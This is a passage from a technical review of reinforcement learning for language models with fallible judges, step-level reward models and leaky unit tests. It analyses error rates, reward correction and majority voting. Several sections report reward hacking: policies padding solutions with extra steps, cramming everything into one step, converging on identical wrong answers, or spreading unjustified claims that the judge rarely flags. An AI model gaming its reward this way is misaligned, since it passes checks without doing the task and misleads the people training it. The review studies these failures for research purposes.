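They summarise the theory as "rate, not fate", meaning that a noisy judge with a positive J slows training but leads to the same final accuracy. Their runs were too short to test this. The claim doesn't hold if training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, as it often does. By their own analysis, b then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a judge with a lower J leaves more wrong solutions. A positive J may not guarantee improvement either. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and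 Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was 0.4.

The theory assumes that the judge's error rates depend only on whether a solution is correct, not on which mistake it contains. The coding experiments could not test this assumption because random flips always satisfy it. The theory also assumes that errors within a group are independent, and *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examines this on 24,998 groups of eight real solutions. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures within a group, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. If a checker rejects every correct solution to a problem, all the rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing from that problem, even if the average J is high.

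### A ten-step solution

Suppose a judge checks each step of a ten-step solution independently and accepts the solution only if it flags none of them. Its detection rate is 0.6 and its false-alarm rate is 0.05. The probability that it accepts the solution is

- 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 if every step is correct
- 0.95⁹ × 0.4 = 0.25 if one step is wrong.

J is therefore 0.35, and wrong solutions should become rarer.

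Now suppose that training leaves only mistakes that the judge detects 3% of the time. It accepts a solution with one such mistake with probability 0.95⁹ × 0.97 = 0.61, which is slightly more than for a flawless solution. J is now −0.01. In general, for T steps of which one is wrong,

J = (1 − f)^(T−1) × (d − f)

where d and f are the rates for single steps. J turns negative as soon as the judge flags a type of wrong step less often than it flags correct steps.

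An average detection rate can hide this. In the next table, the judge catches 84% of calculation slips and 3% of unjustified claims. Slips make up 70% of the mistakes, so the average is still 0.6. The last column assumes that training removes all the slips and leaves the ratio of the other two kinds unchanged.

| Solution | Chance of acceptance | Share before training | Share once the slips are gone |
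|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 0.60 | 50% | 77% |
| One calculation slip | 0.10 | 35% | 0% |
| One unjustified claim | 0.61 | 15% | 23% |

An audit before training would find J = 0.35. During training, accuracy would at first rise from 50% to 77% and the average reward from 0.43 to 0.60. The unjustified claims would then start to spread. With J at −0.01 instead of 0.35, they would spread so slowly that the accuracy curve would at first seem only to have levelled off.

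Detection rates can fall sharply when stronger models write the solutions. Gupta and Joshi cite a drop from 0.68 to 0.17, although this drop did not occur during reinforcement learning.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues show that the pattern of errors matters during training too. They trained two small models on arithmetic and programmed specific mistakes into an exact answer checker. Random errors and systematic rejections of correct answers mostly delayed learning. When the checker systematically accepted certain wrong answers, accuracy either plateaued early or collapsed.

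In one comparison, the pattern of the checker's errors mattered more than how many it made at the start. When the checker accepted answers slightly above or below the true value, accuracy levelled off. Accepting near misses on only one side led to fewer mistakes at first but worse trained models, probably because the reward pushed them to consistently over- or underestimate. In other runs, the checker accepted any answer whose text had a particular feature. Accuracy collapsed when the feature was common and usually appeared in wrong answers, but only levelled off when it usually appeared in correct ones.

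With the exact checker used for one update in ten, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it for half of the updates. Doing the same for step judges would require far more expert labels than an anchor set contains.

### Correcting the reward

If we know the judge's error rates, we can correct the reward. Let FPR be the false positive rate, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts. The corrected reward is

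(r − FPR) / J

Before the correction, a wrong solution earns FPR on average and a correct one earns FPR + J. The correction changes these averages to 0 and 1. In the ten-step example, with FPR = 0.25 and J = 0.35, an accepted solution gets 2.16 and a rejected one gets −0.73. The corrected averages are right, but the variance of the reward is about eight times larger (1/J²).

Group normalisation cancels this correction when the error rates are the same for every solution in the group, because subtracting the average removes the FPR term and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1/J. Suppose the judge accepts two of four solutions. The original rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The corrected rewards are 2.16, 2.16, −0.73 and −0.73, with an average of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 1.44,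 which give the same advantages. The correction changes the advantages only if J is negative, in which case it reverses their signs.

The correction can help when the judge's error rates differ between solutions in the same group. Length is one cause of these differences, because a longer solution gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. The table uses the step rates from the ten-step example.

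| Solution | Chance of acceptance | Corrected reward if accepted | Average corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, flawless | 0.77 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 5 steps, one wrong | 0.33 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 20 steps, flawless | 0.36 | 4.09 | 1 |
| 20 steps, one wrong | 0.15 | 4.09 | 0 |

Without the correction, a flawless 20-step solution receives barely more reward than a flawed five-step one, so training strongly favors short solutions. Correcting the reward at each length with the judge's error rates for that length removes this bias.

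The same approach can't deal with the unjustified claims in the earlier table. We can see how long a solution is, but we don't know which type of mistake it contains, so we can't choose the right rates.

Gupta and Joshi describe two published methods that avoid the cancellation by correcting after normalisation. With real checkers, one improved on a rule-based reward by 1.2 to 2.8 points. The same method failed in another study where the reference answers contained the model's own typical mistakes, even with the true error rates.

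In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), Sumyk and Kosovan used the formula with PPO, a training method that doesn't compare solutions within a group. Their judge decides from the final screenshot whether an agent has completed its task. They estimated its error rates separately for macOS, Windows and Linux, using a third of their tasks. Corrected rewards gave a success rate 5.1 points higher on average than uncorrected ones. This is weak evidence that removing bias helped, because the best results came from models trained on one operating system each, where every reward received the same shift and rescaling. That changes the effective size of the updates and makes the reward for failure negative, and either change could have produced the gain.

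### Sixteen verdicts from one judge

Another approach is to make the judge more accurate before training begins. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) does this by collecting many verdicts from one judge, without human labels or reference answers. Qwen2.5-14B generated eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B then checked every solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided the label of each step. The researchers used these labels to train PRMs based on Qwen2.5-14B.

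They also labelled 788 steps from 75 solutions by hand without seeing the automatic labels. The majority vote agreed with the hand labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single verdict, so voting removed about half of the disagreements. The agreement figures don't show how many of the remaining disagreements are missed errors and how many are false alarms.

A majority vote among 16 verdicts from one judge removes random mistakes but reinforces consistent ones. If the verdicts are independent and each has an 80% chance of flagging a certain wrong step, the majority flags it 99% of the time. If each has only a 20% chance, the majority flags it less than 0.2% of the time.

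Rahman and colleagues trained one type of PRM that gives only verdicts and another that first writes out its reasons. The table shows each type's F1 score on *ProcessBench*.

| Source of the training labels | Verdicts only | With written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Single verdict | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Majority on the whole solution | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Majority on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Judge that sees the correct answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |

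Voting on each step gave the best labels for both types, though they were only slightly better than those from showing the judge the correct answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that a judge shown the answer tends to approve flawed steps when the solution ends correctly and to reject sound ones when it doesn't. Showing the answer still gave better labels than a single verdict without it. Rahman and colleagues did not report a vote among judges shown the answer. The gain from voting doesn't require a strong judge. When Qwen2.5-14B checked the solutions itself, voting on each step raised the score from 61.8 to 65.1.

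They then used the PRMs to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. The PRM checked each step and gave a final yes or no, which became the reward. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the policy reached 47.4% with the PRM that writes reasons and 43.9% when the reward was a check of the final answer. About two thirds of this lead comes from three small competition sets, but the lead doesn't depend on lucky single attempts, since the averages over 16 attempts per problem are 45.2% and 41.4%.

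Training with a fallible judge produces a better policy than training with the correct answers, possibly because the PRM can reject flawed solutions that happen to end correctly. The PRM's labels also came from a larger model, so it may pass on some of that model's knowledge. The benchmarks score only final answers, so they can't show whether the policy's reasoning became sounder.

The verdict-only PRM scored higher on *ProcessBench* but trained a weaker policy, at 44.1%. Accuracy on a fixed set of solutions was therefore a poor predictor of which PRM would give the better reward.

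### Rewards that depend on the number of steps

Rahman and colleagues also tried rewards that used the step verdicts directly, and the policy learned to exploit them. When the share of steps that the PRM accepted made up 40% of the reward, the policy split simple operations into many small steps. One solution grew from 19 steps to 39.

In the ten-step example, if one step is wrong, the judge accepts 89.5% of the steps on average. If the policy splits the correct steps until there are 30 steps in total, the judge accepts 93.2%, although the mistake is still there. Correcting the mistake in the original solution would raise the share to 95%, so padding achieves two thirds of the gain from correcting it.

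Another reward divided each step's credit by the number of steps, so the policy put its whole solution into one step. The unsupervised PRM described earlier also led a policy to write fewer steps. Rahman and colleagues added penalties on the step count to control both kinds of exploitation.

With such a penalty, the step verdicts helped. The best variant reinforced only accepted steps in solutions with a positive advantage, and discouraged only flagged steps in solutions with a negative one. It reached 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% using the final verdict alone.

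They also tried replacing the PRM with a reward for agreeing with the policy's own most common answer. Accuracy collapsed after about 150 updates because the policy learned to give identical wrong answers.

### Leaky test suites

The errors in Rad and colleagues' experiments were artificial. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied the natural errors of unit tests that developers already use. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

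Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 programming tasks with two different sources of reward. The first was the original tests, about three per task, which are "leaky" because they let some wrong programs through. The second was about 105 additional tests per task. Zhang did five runs of 400 updates with each.

The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but had little effect on ability. On 292 other tasks, the version trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). The share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests stayed nearly constant, at 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. This share showed no detectable growth in two other small models trained for 800 updates, though a rise of four points could easily have gone undetected in one of them.

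The errors were concentrated on particular tasks. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and found 77 tasks where the original tests let wrong programs through. On these tasks, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the additional tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the errors. The additional tests are also imperfect. Zhang's audit confirmed that 48% of the 2,821 programs flagged as wrong were wrong.

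The theory can explain why the share stayed constant. A wrong program that always passes the tests gets the same reward as a correct one, so J is 0 for that mistake. Training makes both kinds of program more common and failing programs less common, but the ratio of wrong programs that pass to correct ones stays the same.

Step judges could do worse than tests that never reject a correct program. Such tests raise no false alarms, so their J equals the detection rate and can't be negative for any mistake. A step judge does raise false alarms, so its J can be negative, as it was for the unjustified claims. The models in this study were also small and the tasks short, so a stronger policy might learn to exploit tests that miss some mistakes.

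### Calibrated step rewards

All the rewards so far, except the share of accepted steps, reduce the judge's output to a yes or a no. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), Agnihotri and Kapoor use probabilities instead. Their judge is their company's decision model, which they *calibrate* on 1,024 labelled answers, so that about 80% of the solutions it scores at 0.8 should be correct.

For step rewards, they ask which step contains the first error. Let q(k) be the probability of step k and q(none) the probability that there is no error. For a solution with n steps, the expected share of steps before the first error is

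progress = q(none) + Σ_k q(k) × (k − 1)/n

A latent-variable rater model produces the same kind of probabilities. In the earlier four-step example, the probabilities after one judge reported step 3 give a progress of 0.59.

The step reward combines this with r_out, the probability that the final answer is correct:

r_out + (1 − r_out) × 0.5 × progress

Even when every solution in a group is wrong, this reward can favour those that went wrong later. Checking only the final answer would give them all 0, so the policy would learn nothing from them.

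Agnihotri and Kapoor first trained Qwen3-1.7B on ordinary competition problems using r_out alone. Its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when trained with rewards based on the correct answers. They then trained it on 1,758 problems that the original model mostly failed.

| Reward on the hard problems | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
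| Step reward without the correct answer | 74.1% |
| Check of the final answer | 75.3% |
| Check of the final answer, plus progress for wrong solutions | 75.7% |

The differences between the three trained models are not statistically significant, and each reward had only one training run. The judge was overconfident on the hard problems, giving answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct when only 17% were. As a result, correct solutions earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41. For graded rewards, this gap of 0.32 is the equivalent of J. Agnihotri and Kapoor don't divide by the group's standard deviation, so the gap directly affects how strongly the policy learns. They suggest recalibrating the judge on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

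The evidence that the judge finds real errors is better. For 800 failed solutions, the policy tried again from just before the flagged step and from just after it. It succeeded 13.3% of the time without the flagged step and 6.9% with it. Including a randomly chosen step instead made no difference.

*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains for agents that act in simulated environments. The decision model Jev estimates the probability that each action made progress. The method standardises these probabilities and adds them to the advantage after group normalisation. On household tasks in familiar rooms, this raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 66.3% with ordinary GRPO to 90.0%. The result provides little evidence about judging mathematical steps without the answer, because the steps here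 are actions rather than pieces of an argument, and Jev is told whether the whole attempt succeeded.

In Fan and colleagues' shopping task, differences in average score between kinds of action can teach an agent the wrong behaviour, even when the individual scores are reasonable. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases score low on average and its searches score high. Rewarding high scores directly would have taught the agent to keep searching and buy less. Fan and colleagues noticed this before training and compared each action only with others of the same kind, such as one purchase with another. With this change, the success rate rose from 59.1% to 72.2%.
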